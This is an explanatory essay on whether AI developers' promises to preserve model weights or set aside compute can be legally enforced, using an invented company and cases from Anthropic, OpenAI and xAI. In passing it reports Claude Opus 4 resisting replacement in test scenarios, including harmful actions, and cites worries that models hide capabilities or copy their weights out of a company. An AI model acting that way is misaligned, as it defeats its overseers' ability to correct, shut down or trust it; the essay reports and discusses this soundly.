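# Binding commitments by AI developers to hold model weights or computing power for public benefit

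## What is promised, to whom, and the law it meets

Some AI developers have promised to hold their model weights, or part of their computing power (compute), for the benefit of people other than the developers' owners. We call these promises holding commitments. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file that anyone with the right hardware can copy and run. Compute is used to train and run models, and developers measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations.

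A holding commitment can be as informal as a post on a company's website. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic may well keep its word for decades, but whether anybody could enforce the promise becomes important once the people who made it are no longer in charge. A buyer of the company might prefer to delete the old files or sell them. If the company failed, a bankruptcy judge would oversee the use of its property to pay its creditors, who would want the best price for everything. The buyer and the judge would have to take account of the post only if it gave somebody else a legal right over the weights. In American and English law, a bare announcement for which nobody gave anything in return usually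 does not create such a right.

### Weights and compute as assets

Model weights are expensive to make but cheap to store. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93bn in the first half of 2026. The estimate is based on the prospectus Anthropic filed that October before listing its shares. The sum includes failed experiments and the staff's own use of Claude, so only part of it went into any one set of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

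Guarding the file against theft is harder. A copy of the weights runs exactly as the original does, and making one leaves the original in place. Keeping a backup in a second building therefore costs almost nothing, but a thief can also take a working copy without removing the original. In November 2026, Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anyone who promises to hold a powerful model for thirty years must also protect it from theft for that long.

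A promise to keep a model's weights also doesn't include access to the model unless the company adds that promise. Anthropic said it retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list, requests to a retired model fail and researchers lose access to it. The weights stay in storage, and Anthropic only "hopes" to reopen public access at some point. Running the stored weights would require the code that loads them, suitable chips, and permission to use any licensed software or data the system depends on.

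Publishing a model's weights removes most of their commercial value. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a permissive licence, companies could run it on their own machines and cloud hosts could sell access to it without DeepSeek, as Inc. Russia recalled in December 2026. This competition pushes the price of access down towards the cost of the compute. Publication also weakens the developer's legal position, because developers protect weights largely as trade secrets and that protection ends once the weights are public. Whether copyright covers weights at all is unsettled. Publication is about the most reliable way to keep weights available to the public, because nobody can recall the copies, but a lender who had counted on selling the weights would lose nearly all of their value.

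Weights also lose value with age. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and, according to its own list, retired it a year later. If developers keep retiring models at that pace, a developer that opens its weights to researchers after five years gives up little revenue, though old weights may still reveal methods a rival would pay for.

Compute is different because developers mostly rent it. Cloud providers own the data centres and chips on which Anthropic's models run. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475bn of purchase commitments, much of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic spent $482m on property and equipment in half a year, compared with some $321.4bn of leases it had signed that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of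 Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Published totals vary because the measures in the prospectus overlap. Even the dedicated data centres Anthropic plans would be leased, with rent of $125.2bn over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

So a developer usually has a right to use somebody else's chips, along with a large debt. An hour that a chip sits idle is lost, and not even a neutral custodian can store it for later use. A developer that promises compute is therefore committing to keep paying for it.

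Promising computing power also means giving up something scarce. Anthropic has told investors that demand exceeds its available compute, and it runs all its work from one shared pool, so any hours given to outsiders leave less for training or serving customers. Two per cent of its compute bill for the first half of 2026, which Tom's Hardware gives as $8.95bn, would have been about $180m. In a slump, customers can mostly cut their use at little or no notice, as Kahn pointed out, but the developer still owes rent on its computing power. It would then have spare hours that cost nothing extra to give away, but would be least able to pay the rent.

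### Who is to benefit

The widest class of beneficiary is the public. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It distinguishes three methods: sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. Commitments to hold weights or computing power belong to the first two. The paper also cites the missions of leading developers, including OpenAI's charter, whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits". The legal difficulty is that no member of the public has a better right to sue than any other. Where the law lets anyone sue for the public at large, it is usually a state attorney general.

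A developer can promise to hold model weights for public benefit without publishing them. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme with three pillars, which are the redistribution of gains, the transfer of technology and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. On that view, a trusted body might hold a dangerous model for the public's benefit and give very few people access to it.

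Named third parties are easier for the law to handle. A university or a corporate customer can sign a contract, pay, take delivery of a copy and sue. Their interests are also fairly concrete. Customers want the model they built a product on to keep working, and researchers want old models to compare with new ones. But a named party can also waive its rights, settle for little or shut down, and anyone who benefited through it has no say.

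The AI systems themselves are another possible beneficiary. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists potential risks to model welfare among the downsides of retiring models, a concern the company had earlier called the most speculative of its reasons for preserving weights. Starlight's unfinished essay *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026) goes much further, arguing that many older Claude models are so averse to retirement that retiring them disrespects them. The evidence is weak for such a strong conclusion because it relies heavily on what models say about themselves, which training shapes. Newer models show much less aversion in the same data. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the developer, but a change in training that altered only how the models talk would produce the same result.

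An AI system is not a legal person in the United States or England, so it cannot own property, make a contract or sue. A human being or an institution would have to enforce a promise made for a model's sake. The closest existing legal form is the purpose trust, which has a stated purpose but no person as beneficiary.

### An invented developer

Each legal form can be tested on the same facts by using an invented company, Pellworth AI, Inc. Pellworth is a Delaware corporation with its head office in California, and it rents most of its compute. It has published this promise on its website: "We will keep the weights of every model we release for thirty years, give researchers access to them after five, and devote 2% of our yearly chip-hours to public research."

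| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| All assets | $30bn |
| of which model weights | $6bn |
| Secured debt | $24bn |
| Unsecured debt | $20bn |

The secured lenders have a claim over everything Pellworth owns, including the weights. The company owes $14bn more than its assets are worth, so any value the promise takes out of those assets reduces what some creditor is repaid.

Pellworth is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic, which has the same form, explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a PBC must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. This duty allows Pellworth's directors to spend money on keeping old weights but does not oblige them to keep any particular file.

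### Definite, binding, durable

A promise is definite if a judge could tell from its words and the facts whether the company had broken it. A promise of "broadly distributed benefits" does not meet this test. Pellworth's promise to keep weights comes close, because deleting the only copy of a released model would plainly be a breach, but it does not specify when the thirty years begin or whether a model counts as "released" if only a few customers ever used it. The term "access" is less definite. It might mean a copy of the file, a supervised session on Pellworth's premises or the ability to send the model questions, and these differ greatly in cost and risk.

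The compute promise contains a number but is still imprecise. If Pellworth runs 100,000 chips around the clock, it uses 876 million chip-hours a year, and 2% of that is about 17.5 million, equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year. But if "our" chip-hours means only hours on chips that Pellworth owns, the company could owe very little by renting most of its chips. And if an hour on a worn-out chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, Pellworth can meet the target with its oldest hardware.

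A promise is binding if someone other than Pellworth can enforce it in court. Pellworth's website statement is probably not binding, however carefully a lawyer words it, because no one gave anything in return for it and it names nobody who could claim under it. A signed agreement with a university would be binding if the university gave something in return.

A durable promise must also remain enforceable after Pellworth is sold, merged, restructured or becomes insolvent. The university's agreement can be binding and still fall to a fraction of its face value if Pellworth files for bankruptcy. Published weights don't depend on enforcement in this way. Even if nobody could have forced Pellworth to publish them, the public's copies will survive the company without help from a court.

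### Claims, ownership, trusts and bankruptcy

A commitment can be binding but not durable, largely because a contractual claim is different from ownership. A contract gives rights against the party that made it, while ownership gives rights in the thing itself that hold against almost everyone. Suppose Pellworth agrees to deliver a copy of its weights to a university in 2031, then sells all its assets in 2029. The university can sue Pellworth, but the buyer usually owes it nothing unless the buyer took over the agreement. The university is in a far better position if it already has the copy on its own machines and a licence to use it. Pellworth can arrange this for weights because it can hand over a copy and keep its own, but it can't hand over chips that it only rents.

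In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to property and must use it for the beneficiaries or for a purpose. The trustee's personal creditors cannot take it. A charitable trust has a public purpose, and the state attorney general is its main enforcer. If Pellworth had transferred a set of weights to an independent trustee years ago, with its lenders' agreement and while it could still pay its debts, those weights would ordinarily no longer be among its assets.

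The lenders' agreement matters because they are secured creditors, which means they have a claim on particular assets and are paid from those assets before other creditors. If Pellworth defaults, they can have the weights sold. Any right Pellworth grants to someone else after the lenders have properly registered their claim will generally rank behind that claim. Unsecured creditors, such as suppliers and holders of ordinary bonds, share what remains.

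Bankruptcy is the court process for a company that cannot pay its debts. Under Chapter 11 of the federal Bankruptcy Code, the company normally keeps operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells its assets and distributes the money. Either filing halts most attempts to collect debts from the company and creates a bankruptcy estate, which includes everything the company owns when it files. The estate gets no better rights to that property than the company had, so a genuine limit on Pellworth's ownership of its weights would still apply in bankruptcy.

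Promises that rest on contract alone are more exposed to bankruptcy. If both sides still have obligations under a contract, a bankrupt company may, with the court's approval, "reject" it. The company then stops performing, and the other party has a claim for damages. A laboratory that had planned a year of experiments around Pellworth's chip-hours would lose the hours and become an unsecured creditor.

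## Promises to keep, reserve or release model weights

A developer can promise to keep a model's weights in storage, withhold them from its commercial partners, or release them to everyone. Developers have publicly made all three kinds of promise, and how far a court could enforce one depends heavily on its wording.

### Keeping the file

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and of those it deploys "for significant internal use moving forward". The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The core commitment is as definite as Pellworth's promise to keep its weights, but its scope is less clear. Anthropic gave no threshold for "significant", so it is unclear whether a model that fifty engineers used for a month would count. Developers also produce many versions of a model's weights during and after training,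 and Anthropic didn't specify which of them it would keep.

The time limit causes more trouble. It is clear while Anthropic is in business, but a company can sell everything it owns and still exist as a shell, and a merger can end its separate existence while its business continues. Read literally, the promise would still bind the shell, which no longer has the weights, and might lapse after a merger even though the merged business still has them. Pellworth's thirty-year promise avoids this problem because its term doesn't depend on Pellworth's survival, although someone would still have to carry it out.

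Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to store the record with the weights. It did not promise to act on the answers. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a support page.

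Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users of claude.ai can still talk to the model, and developers can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. The company also started a newsletter for the model's essays, weekly for at least three months, because Opus 3 had expressed a wish in its interview to keep sharing its "musings". Anthropic has not said how long access will last, so a researcher planning a two-year study of Opus 3 has no guarantee of being able to finish it. The company also declined to commit to the same treatment for other models.

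Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its models to have, restates the announcement's promise with two changes. It narrows the promise by making an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and extends it by adding that Anthropic will "try to find a way" to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. Neither change is very definite. Legally required deletion is only an example, which leaves Anthropic to decide what else is extreme, and a company could claim to have tried after very little effort. Courts sometimes enforce promises of effort in commercial contracts, but they need a goal and a standard to measure the effort against. The constitution also expresses a hope, weaker than a promise to try, of reviving retired models if that would be right for them.

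Government intervention is a realistic possibility. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, recalled that the US government had pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Withdrawing a model is much milder than destroying its weights, but a developer that makes a thirty-year promise should expect some government to ask for a more severe measure during that time.

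Anthropic's most definite promise about old models is to give notice before retiring them. According to the company's running list of retirements, customers who use a publicly released model get at least 60 days' warning. A court could check compliance by comparing the dates of the notice and the retirement.

### Reserving a future model

OpenAI reserved rights to technology that did not exist yet. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Willison's blog post *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the resulting term would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The most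 powerful models would then stay with OpenAI, whose stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity.

This arrangement has a legal advantage over a promise to keep something. A licensee can use only what the owner has licensed, so OpenAI would not have needed to recover rights it had never granted. The trigger was the weak point, because a judge would have struggled to apply the charter's definition, which does not specify which work counts, which humans the systems have to beat, or at what cost.

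The two companies apparently wanted a firmer definition. Willison recounts a report by The Information that their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100bn. That is easier to check, though someone would still have to forecast the profits. It also has little to do with the charter's definition, since a system might do most human work and earn far less than $100bn because rivals were selling the same thing cheaply. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide until October 2025 that it had reached AGI. This gave it leverage over Microsoft, which was reportedly nervous about an early declaration.

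Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. This made a declaration more trustworthy, but it would now have much less effect. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI had originally held such models back. A finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case. Models that OpenAI built only for internal use or research counted as research. Microsoft kept its rights to the weights of other models and the code that runs them.

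An amendment in April 2026 removed most of what was left. OpenAI (2026) described a non-exclusive licence for Microsoft through 2032 and revenue payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". AGI doesn't appear in the announcement. Willison inferred from this that the clause was dead, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had traded exclusivity for certainty. (The newspaper also has Microsoft keeping a licence after 2032. OpenAI's announcement supports only the period through 2032.)

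The reservation was probably enforceable between OpenAI and Microsoft, but it didn't last, because the parties to a contract can usually change it if both agree. The public, for whose benefit OpenAI had held AGI back, was not a party. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to agree to the changes. In October 2025 Microsoft backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, and in April 2026 OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

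If Pellworth wanted to reserve its most powerful future models in the same way, it would need a trigger that an outsider could apply, such as a stated score on a named test run by a named laboratory. It would also need a procedure for replacing the test, because AI benchmarks tend to become too easy within a few years, and it would have to give someone outside the deal a veto over changes.

### Releasing old models

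Release is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether the weights are available to download. The vague parts are usually the date and the licence. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that his company xAI would open each version of its Grok model once the next was fully out, and that it would open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was mature and stable. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 that August. This kept the promise, but xAI chose the date and used a custom licence that restricts using the model to build competing ones, and that is far less permissive than the licence for the first Grok model in 2024. Musk then said that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months. A judge could decide whether xAI had met that deadline, since "about" might excuse a delay of a few weeks but hardly one of two years. But like Pellworth's website statement, Musk's promise was probably not binding.

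A developer also needs the right to release its weights. OpenAI's list of the October 2025 changes included a new ability to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. This suggests that its contract with Microsoft had previously prevented it from releasing at least some models. If Pellworth had already sold a cloud provider exclusive rights to its models, releasing them after five years would breach its contract with the provider.

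General support for open weights commits a company to very little. In July 2026 Constantin described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on the subject, but signing such a letter does not oblige a company to release the weights of any particular model.

Anthropic's promise to keep its weights prompted calls for it to publish them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz thought this request unreasonable because the old weights would reveal trade secrets. He also doubted that publication would be good for the models, if their welfare matters. Anyone could alter a published model and run it for any purpose, and he would not want that for an uploaded copy of himself.

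### Reasons to keep old weights

The case for storing weights doesn't depend on any view about whether models have an inner life. Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes as a sceptic, dismisses the idea that a retired model has morally relevant preferences but fully supports archiving weights. Researchers' need to compare old models with new ones is reason enough. Häggström regards that reason as fairly uncontroversial in *On model weight preservation*, even though he goes on to criticise Anthropic's promise.

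Users also have an interest, mainly in being able to run the model. Häggström recalls that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back because of a public outcry. OpenAI later shut the model down for good, although more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Users had called GPT-4o a friend and a lifesaver, while doctors had linked it to psychotic episodes. Strong demand for an old model can therefore be a reason to take it out of service, but it isn't much of a reason to destroy the weights, which researchers might need to find out what went wrong.

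Anthropic's safety reason for storing weights comes from its own tests. When Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional scenarios, it argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if they find retirement less threatening. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no experiment in which models resisted shutdown less when they knew their weights would be stored.

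Mowshowitz argues more broadly that future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones, and will form expectations from it. He concludes that a developer that wants to reach agreements with capable AI systems later should build a record of considerate behaviour now, while doing so requires little sacrifice. Häggström objects that a developer which has to adjust its policies to avoid provoking an AI should never have deployed that AI. I think this is a good argument about what to deploy, but it gives little guidance to a company that already has such a model and must decide what to do with the weights.

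Some critics think the whole practice misleads people. The Decoder argues that companies encourage vulnerable users to see a mind in a chatbot when they write about a model's wellbeing and give it a newsletter. This criticism applies more to the interviews and essays than to storing the weights, which a company can justify on research grounds alone.

### Whether storage helps the model

The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise as a precedent but doubts that storing a file would help AI systems survive, even if some of them have interests that matter morally. It argues that the being with those interests might be a particular set of chips running the weights, or a single conversation that passes from one set of chips to another, and that keeping a copy of the weights on a disk preserves neither.

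The essay compares the weights to DNA. If someone kept your DNA after your death and later used it to create people who led happy lives, you would not have survived as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for anything you had suffered. An obvious objection is that weights encode a model's psychology, while DNA does not encode a person's. The essay responds with a second case, in which a person in a distant galaxy happens to have both your genes and your psychology. That person's mere existence would not keep you alive either.

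This case is less decisive than the first, because your distant double has no causal connection with you, whereas a developer that revives a model copies it from the original file. The essay also considers whether a being can survive through a later copy that inherits its psychology. If so, storage might help some instances of a model, but most of the copies that once ran on a developer's servers would leave no such successor. Keeping all of the hardware would avoid that problem but would be unaffordable.

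The same doubts weaken the safety argument. A system that does not regard its stored weights as its own survival has no reason to find them reassuring. Developers could train a model to want its weights kept and then keep them, but they could just as well train it to want something else that is easy to provide. The essay more modestly suggests explaining the question to models in their retirement interviews and asking what they prefer. When its author tried this informally, instances of two Claude models preferred that their weights be modified rather than preserved exactly. Self-reports by models are weak evidence, but these suggest that a promise made for a model's sake could preserve the wrong thing.

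Storage also fails to answer Starlight's complaint, which concerns the retirement itself.

### When a model should be deleted

Häggström argues that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights. Developers test models before release, but a capable model may hide what it can do, and people have often discovered new abilities in models months after release. A developer might therefore learn after deployment that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. It would have to shut the model down quickly, and if it kept the weights, a thief might take them or an AI system might copy them out of the company. Häggström thinks that if the danger is severe enough, the company should break its promise and delete the weights, and that if it can foresee such a situation, it shouldn't make the promise.

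It is reasonable to worry that a promise to keep model weights could oblige a company to keep a dangerous model, but the company could write an exception for such models into the promise. *Model weight preservation* takes the danger seriously and expects a promise with safety exceptions to be more credible than an absolute one. Few people would believe that a company would keep a model that designs weapons whatever the risk, and doubting that part of the promise would give them reason to doubt the rest. An absolute promise might in theory put a developer in a stronger position to strike deals with an uncooperative AI system, but only if the system believed it.

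A commenter on Häggström's essay proposed an option between ordinary storage and deletion, which is to move a dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection, where safety researchers could study it for a period before it is permanently deleted. This would reduce the risk of theft considerably, though the staff with access would remain a weak point.

An exception makes the promise less definite. Anthropic's exception for "extreme cases" lets Anthropic decide what counts as extreme, and a future owner might include a case where an old model embarrasses the company in a lawsuit. Pellworth could do better by naming the decision-makers. Its promise might allow deletion only if a court or regulator orders it, or if two of three named outside experts conclude in writing that even offline storage would be too dangerous. Pellworth would have to publish the decision and, unless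 the experts thought the delay was dangerous, wait thirty days before deleting the weights. A judge could then check whether Pellworth had followed the procedure without having to assess the danger.

No exception of this kind works once Pellworth has published a model.

### If the developer closes

Anthropic's promise ends with the company, and Mowshowitz noted that this makes the models' fate depend on Anthropic's. He proposed that Anthropic commit to having others take over any weights it cannot yet release safely and hold them until release becomes safe. The constitution's promise to "try" partly meets this proposal. A more definite commitment would name the successor and the event that triggers the handover, such as a bankruptcy filing or a vote to dissolve. The successor would also need everything required to run the weights, and enough money to maintain it all.

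Storage would take little of that money. At a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, a two-terabyte model costs $480 a year to store. Three copies kept for thirty years would cost about $43,000, and if Pellworth had released 40 such models, the total would be roughly $1.7m, less than 0.01% of its assets. *Model weight preservation* gives an even lower figure of under $100 a year for a single copy of one Claude model, but this figure came from asking three chatbots, so it is weak evidence. Security would cost far more than storage, and so would keeping the software usable, because chips and programs change a great deal in thirty years and somebody has to adapt the old code or maintain the old machines.

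Low storage costs make Pellworth's promise easier to keep, but they also mean that its creditors would save almost nothing by deleting the files. The creditors would mainly want to sell the weights, and they might want to end the researchers' access in order to do so.

### Proving that the file still exists

If Pellworth quietly deleted an old, unused model, outsiders would probably never find out. Cryptographers have developed a method called proof of retrievability, which lets customers who store large files with a cloud company check that the files are still there. Pellworth could use it to show regularly that it still holds the weights, without handing them over.

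Pellworth would begin by making a fingerprint of the file. It adds a small amount of redundant data, so that it could rebuild the whole file from any 99% of the pieces. It then cuts the result into 4,000-byte blocks, about 500 million for a two-terabyte model. A program called a hash function turns each block into a 32-byte code, and changing even one bit of the block produces a completely different code. Pellworth combines these codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results until one code is left after 29 rounds. It publishes this code as the fingerprint.

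Next, an outside checker picks 460 block numbers at random and sends them to Pellworth as a challenge, for example once a month. The numbers must be unpredictable, because otherwise Pellworth could keep those blocks and delete the others.

Pellworth responds by sending the 460 blocks, each with the 29 codes that connect it to the fingerprint. The checker hashes each block, combines the result with the first code, hashes again, and repeats this with the remaining codes, then compares the final result with the published fingerprint. Pellworth can't make up a block that passes, because no known method would find one in a realistic amount of time. The blocks in each response total less than two megabytes. Thirty years of monthly checks would reveal only about 0.03% of the weights, and Pellworth could avoid revealing any by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the blocks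 match without disclosing them.

So few checks are enough because missing blocks soon show up in a random sample. Suppose 1% of the blocks are missing. Each pick then has a 99% chance of landing on a block that Pellworth still has, and the chance that all 460 picks do so is

0.99^460 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

The checker therefore has about a 99% chance of detecting the loss. This chance depends on the share of blocks missing and hardly at all on the size of the file. If only 0.1% of the blocks are missing, a single round would detect the loss about 37% of the time, and twelve monthly rounds with fresh numbers would detect it more than 99% of the time. Such small losses are harmless in the meantime because Pellworth can still rebuild the file from the redundant data.

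A successful check shows that Pellworth has the file it registered, but that file may not be the model it deployed. Pellworth could register two terabytes of random numbers and pass every month as long as it kept them. To rule this out, an auditor would have to run the file when it is registered and compare its output with the public service's, or confirm that Pellworth's servers were loading the same file. Pellworth would also keep passing if it registered an encrypted file and later lost the key, even though nobody could use the file.

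The checks also can't show that Pellworth will keep the file. Pellworth could pass a check on Monday and delete every copy on Tuesday. The failed check a month later would be good evidence for anyone with a right to sue, but the model would be lost unless someone else already had a copy.

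## Promises to set aside computing power

A promise of computing power has to specify how many chip-hours the developer owes and when, because there is no stored file for an outsider to check before the hours fall due. The best-known compute pledge in AI left most of this unspecified.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's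 requests for chips.

The pledge's wording makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise than those reports suggest. The phrase "to date" fixed the total as of July 2023, so the pledge would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. If its compute grew tenfold, 20% of the old total would be 2% of the new one. "Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also chips a cloud provider had agreed to deliver later.

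The pledge also didn't specify how much computing power OpenAI had to supply each year. For example, OpenAI could have met a pledge of 20 million chip-hours over four years by supplying 5 million a year, or by supplying 1 million in each of the first three years and 17 million in the last. If the pledge allowed the second schedule, nobody could have proved a breach in May 2024, when the pledge was ten months old.

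It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. In the summer of 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, and OpenAI told a group of US senators that it had never meant the pledge for one team alone. This version promises more computing power in total but defines its purpose much more loosely. A company could count the computing power used to train a model to refuse harmful requests, which it would have to do anyway to sell the model. OpenAI could therefore have kept this promise while giving the team very little.

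Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise because it published neither its total computing power nor the share it had given the team. A lawsuit would also have had little chance of succeeding, since the team's members were OpenAI's own employees and management could close the team.

### Terms a judge could apply

Pellworth's promise of 2% of its yearly chip-hours would need several changes before a judge could apply it. The yearly total should include every hour on chips that Pellworth owns, leases or uses through a cloud provider, weighted by the speed of the chip.

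The type of chip matters as well as its speed. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* cites Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, who noted that Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, serve a narrower group of users than Nvidia's. He was discussing how easily an owner could lease out the chips, but the limitation would also affect researchers. A laboratory with software written for Nvidia chips might have to rewrite much of it before it could use donated TPU time.

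The usefulness of the hours also depends on how they are scheduled. The 17.5 million chip-hours that Pellworth would owe in a year could be 2,000 chips running all year or 10,000 chips running for 73 days. Hundreds of small projects could share the 2,000 chips, but a group that wanted to train a large model would need the 10,000, all connected and available at the same time. If Pellworth supplied the same number of hours in scattered one-hour slots, they would be of little use to either kind of user.

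When a company promises computing time, it is easy to overlook whether other customers will have priority over the people it was promised to. Cloud companies sell cheap capacity that they can take back at short notice when another customer needs it. If Pellworth offered researchers hours on these terms, it would interrupt their work most often when chips were scarce, which is also when they would find it hardest to get time elsewhere.

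Someone also has to measure how much computing power the developer sets aside. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and customers, or what share of it comes from each type of chip. An outsider would therefore have no figures from which to calculate a percentage of the total. But the software that assigns jobs to chips normally keeps a log, and an auditor with access to it under the contract could add up the hours without seeing what the jobs contained.

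A better promise might therefore require Pellworth to give a named research council 2% of the chip-hours Pellworth used in the previous quarter, weighted by chip speed, every quarter. At least half would come in blocks of 1,000 or more connected chips, with the same priority as Pellworth's own training runs, and an independent auditor would check the count. The council could carry unused hours forward for a year. This would still be only a contract term, but the council would know what it was owed and could prove any shortfall.

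### Universal basic compute and donated credits

Altman wondered on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 whether people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, resell, or donate to something like cancer research.

He offered this as speculation and did not say who would supply the compute or how much. A single promise would give each person very little. If Pellworth divided its 2% among 340 million Americans, each would get about three minutes of one chip's time a year, worth about 15 cents at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Giving everyone an hour a day would take about 14 million chips running constantly, 142 times Pellworth's whole fleet.

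Most people given a share of computing power would have no use for it and would sell it, so in practice the scheme would resemble a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute. The best argument for the scheme is that it could give people some protection if AI systems took over a large part of paid work, because compute might become more valuable as wages fell. But the protection would fail if chips became cheap while the profits went to the owners of the models, land or power stations.

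The amounts developers have given to public research are far smaller. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of its National AI Research Resource to give academics access to AI tools and compute. Microsoft offered the pilot $20m in cloud credits, and Nvidia offered $30m in support, most of it computing time. OpenAI offered up to $1m in credits for research on safety and social effects, and up to $250,000 more for colleges that serve minority students. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to Claude.

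These offers specified the kind of help and who would get it, although "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum. A $1m credit buys $1m of service at the developer's list price, but supplying that service can cost the developer much less. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $1m of credits would use about $150,000 of compute. But if the developer is turning away paying customers because it lacks chips, it gives up closer to the full $1m.

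Credits for using a model also don't let researchers do everything they could do with chips. They can test how the model answers, but they usually can't train a different model or examine the weights.

AMP, a public benefit corporation founded in January 2026, has announced a Public Wealth Fund that promises the public money but no computing power. The company is building what it calls an independent AI grid to supply compute to laboratories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. According to its *Key Facts and Figures* (2026), AMP has "set aside" a meaningful portion of its profits between 2026 and 2030 for the fund, which it estimates at about $500m. The fund gives priority to direct payments to local communities for education and other needs arising from the spread of AI.

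The promise of money is also indefinite. AMP doesn't say what percentage of its profits it will give, and it can't set aside profits before it earns them. If the portion were 10%, AMP would have to make $5bn in profit by 2030 to reach its estimate. By May 2026, the project had $1.3bn in committed private capital. AMP was also still asking the public how to distribute the money. These gaps would make it hard for a community that received nothing to show that AMP owed it anything.

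### What 1% would amount to

Kahawatungu, a Kenyan news site, added up the compute contracts named in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus and reached roughly $637bn. The contracts are with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. Giving away even 1% of that compute would be worth about $6.4bn over the life of the contracts, more than 200 times what Nvidia offered the National Science Foundation's pilot. At $3 per chip per hour, that would keep some 24,000 chips running for ten years.

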